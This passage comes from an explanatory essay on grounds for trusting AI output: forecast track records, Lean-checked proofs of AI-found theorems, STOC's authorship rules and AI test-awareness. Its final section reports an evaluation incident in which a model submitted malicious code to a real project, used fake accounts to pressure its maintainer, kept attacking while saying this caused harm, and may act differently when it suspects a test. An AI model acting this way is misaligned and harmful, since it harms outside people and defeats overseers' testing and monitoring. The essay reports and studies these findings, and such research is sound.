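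Having someone to blame would do little to make any single forecast more trustworthy. Suppose a bot gives a 10% chance that a strike will close a port, and one does. A shipping company that lost money could not show that the bot was wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If the bot gave 10% to 100 separate events and 40 of them happened, the company would have a much stronger complaint. Consequences for forecasters therefore make more sense when they depend on a long record. For example, if a client paid according to the average score, forecasters would expect to earn most by stating the probabilities they believed.

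A buyer also has to know which bot the record belongs to. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten. With that many entrants, some will do well partly by luck, so a buyer should check how a bot performs in the following season. A record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence of how well a bot can forecast events ten years away.

### What a proof checker does

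Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how someone found the two factors. Mathematical proofs can work the same way if their authors write them in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. Lean's checking program confirms that each step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. It applies the same rules whether the author is a famous mathematician, a student or an AI system.

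In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an important problem in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, and that the proof checker Lean accepted it.

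PSI explains the conjecture with a dial connected to on-off switches. The dial's reading is always between 0 and 1, and each group of switches adds or subtracts a fixed amount when all of its switches are on. With four switches, the reading might be

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. The influence of a switch is the change in the reading when someone flips it, squared and averaged over all settings of the switches. Here the influence is 0.25 for switch 4, 0.02 for switches 1 and 2, and 0.01 for switch 3.

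The conjecture is that every such dial has at least one fairly influential switch. More precisely, it states that if v is the variance of the reading and d is the largest number of switches in a group, then some switch has an influence of at least a constant times a fixed power of v/d, however many switches there are. This implies that a quantum computer usually cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Anyone can check the example by going through its 16 settings, but the general claim covers too many dials to test one by one, so it needs a proof.

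Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, accepted its proof before he understood it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he says he did so because the proof has a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone through it and understood it. The experts complete Hardwig's chain of deference. The certificate differs because it would support the proof even if no human had understood it yet.

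Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* records that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew an earlier proof of the same conjecture after another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step. The proof had named authors with reputations to lose, and other experts could read every line. Openness allowed Ivanishvili to find the flaw, and accountability probably helped get the proof withdrawn, but neither prevented the faulty step, which a proof checker would have rejected.

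Checking the output is therefore a third basis for relying on a judgment, besides following how it was made and knowing that someone accountable stands behind it. People still need some transparency, because they need good reason to rely on the checker. But a proof checker's core program can be fairly small, many people can inspect it, and others can write a second checker to test the first.

### Why someone still has to read the statement

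A Lean certificate shows that a formal statement is true, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Lean would accept a proof that "every whole number that is both even and odd is prime", because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A mistake in a definition can similarly produce an impressive-looking theorem that applies to nothing.

A statement can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose someone had translated the conjecture as "for every v and d, at least one switch must have some positive amount of influence". This sounds similar, but mathematicians had already proved it, with an amount that shrinks exponentially as d grows. The new proof gives an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/d⁶ when v is fixed. If d is 100, 1/d⁶ is one trillionth, while 1/2¹⁰⁰ is about a million trillion times smaller. The weaker statement would not have settled the question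 about quantum computers. Readers should also have Lean list the axioms a proof uses, because a file can declare an unproved assumption as an axiom.

Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much easier than reading the proof. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need 604 days to finish it, and would understand very little at that speed. The difficulty of following such a proof is close to what Humphreys meant by essential opacity, but it gives no reason to doubt the result.

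Mathematicians still want more than a certificate that a proof is correct. When OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, almost no human had understood any of the proofs, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards one of these results, and she described the proof as "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". A certificate can justify her belief that the theorem is true without showing why it is true or what to try next.

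### Authors who must explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded to AI by making people more accountable for their papers. Its committee noticed that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The rules for the 2027 conference include the following:

- Every listed author must be human, and the authors are fully responsible for what they submit.
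- Submissions carry the authors' names and are public, partly because authors "should be willing to stand behind their work".
- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- An author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

The STOC committee wants more than correct proofs. Researchers also use the conference to meet, and the committee worries about talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own results. Reviewers may reject a paper because the author's talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, so they could reject a correct theorem with a Lean certificate. This makes sense if they are choosing speakers, but it would be a bad way to decide which theorems to believe.

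A recorded video is also a limited test, since nobody can interrupt with a question and an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI. The STOC list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years, so watching a 25-minute video for each would take almost 700 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may if they suspect that the authors don't understand their paper.

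In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences must require detailed disclosure of AI use to protect the integrity of mathematics. Disclosure helps people decide who deserves credit, and it may help reviewers decide how carefully to read a proof that no computer has checked. But once Lean has accepted a proof of the intended statement, disclosure adds almost no further reason to believe the result.

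### A system that may recognise a test

A hurricane model produces the same forecast whether or not anyone plans to score it, but some AI agents, which take actions as well as give answers, may behave differently when they detect signs of a test. If so, a good record in testing may not predict their behavior in ordinary use.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity task in a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.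 UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these additions, the model answered more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would cause harm and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

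Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three Claude models. People also do things they have called wrong, but Peters could reply that other people will hold them to what they said. In this comparison, the researchers learned little about what a model would do by asking for its judgment.

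Reading the model's reasoning did not solve the problem either. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, but its reasons did not support that conclusion. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence that the maintainer *was* an AI. Anthropic's monitoring of its own systems would probably have missed a similar case, because the stated reasoning made the actions look acceptable. Asking a model afterwards is no more dependable. In separate experiments by UK AISI, models that had tried to cheat described it as wrong less than half the time.

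In the July incident, the model's belief that people were simulated may have made it behave worse. Testers also worry that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. All the models in UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* could reliably tell test scenarios from real use when prompted to try. The institute found no spontaneous sabotage in those tests, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised them as tests.

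A clean test record is weaker evidence if the system never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test but sometimes does otherwise. If it classifies a share s of n tests this way, only the other n(1 − s) are informative, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour after a clean record rises from about 3/n to about 3/(n(1 − s)). The table shows the effect on 3,000 clean tests.

| Share of tests the system suspects | Informative tests | Misbehaviour rate they can rule out |
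|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | Above 0.2% |
| 95% | 150 | Above 2% |
| 99% | 30 | Above 10% |
| All | 0 | None |

A million more tests would not help in the last row's case, and testers don't know which row applies to them. Anthropic reports that its models' awareness of being tested is significant but "not always verbalized", so counting explicit mentions of a test will underestimate how often that awareness is present.

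Opacity matters more when an AI agent may recognise tests, because researchers then need to know why it behaved well before they can tell whether it will continue to. They can ignore a weather model's inner workings because they score it in the same conditions in which people use it. Humans also behave differently when observed. Drivers slow down near speed cameras, for example, but other people understand why they do it and roughly what they will do afterwards. An AI agent's reasons may be less familiar, as Hill argued about AI mistakes.

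The agent's own explanation may not be faithful, so researchers could look for an internal pattern that represents suspicion that it is being tested, suppress that pattern, and see whether the agent behaves worse. Anthropic has already used evidence from inside Mythos 5 to argue that, while taking some reckless actions, the model was aware that they were transgressive. Such evidence is fallible, but it can help researchers find a cause that they could not identify from test scores.

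Accountability worked reasonably well after the July incident. The institute published a report within days, Anthropic published its own assessment in October, and both are sharing evidence with METR, an independent evaluator. This may help prevent a repeat, but having someone accountable for Mythos 5 does not show how the next model will behave when it detects no sign of a test.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, made no attacks in the same comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often considered that someone might be testing it. A company choosing between the two models should probably still prefer Opus 5.5, but it can't assume the model would be as careful in a task that looked real. UK AISI's more immediate remedy is to improve its test environments so that models cannot cause harm however they behave. This protects people even while the causes of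 that behaviour remain unclear.
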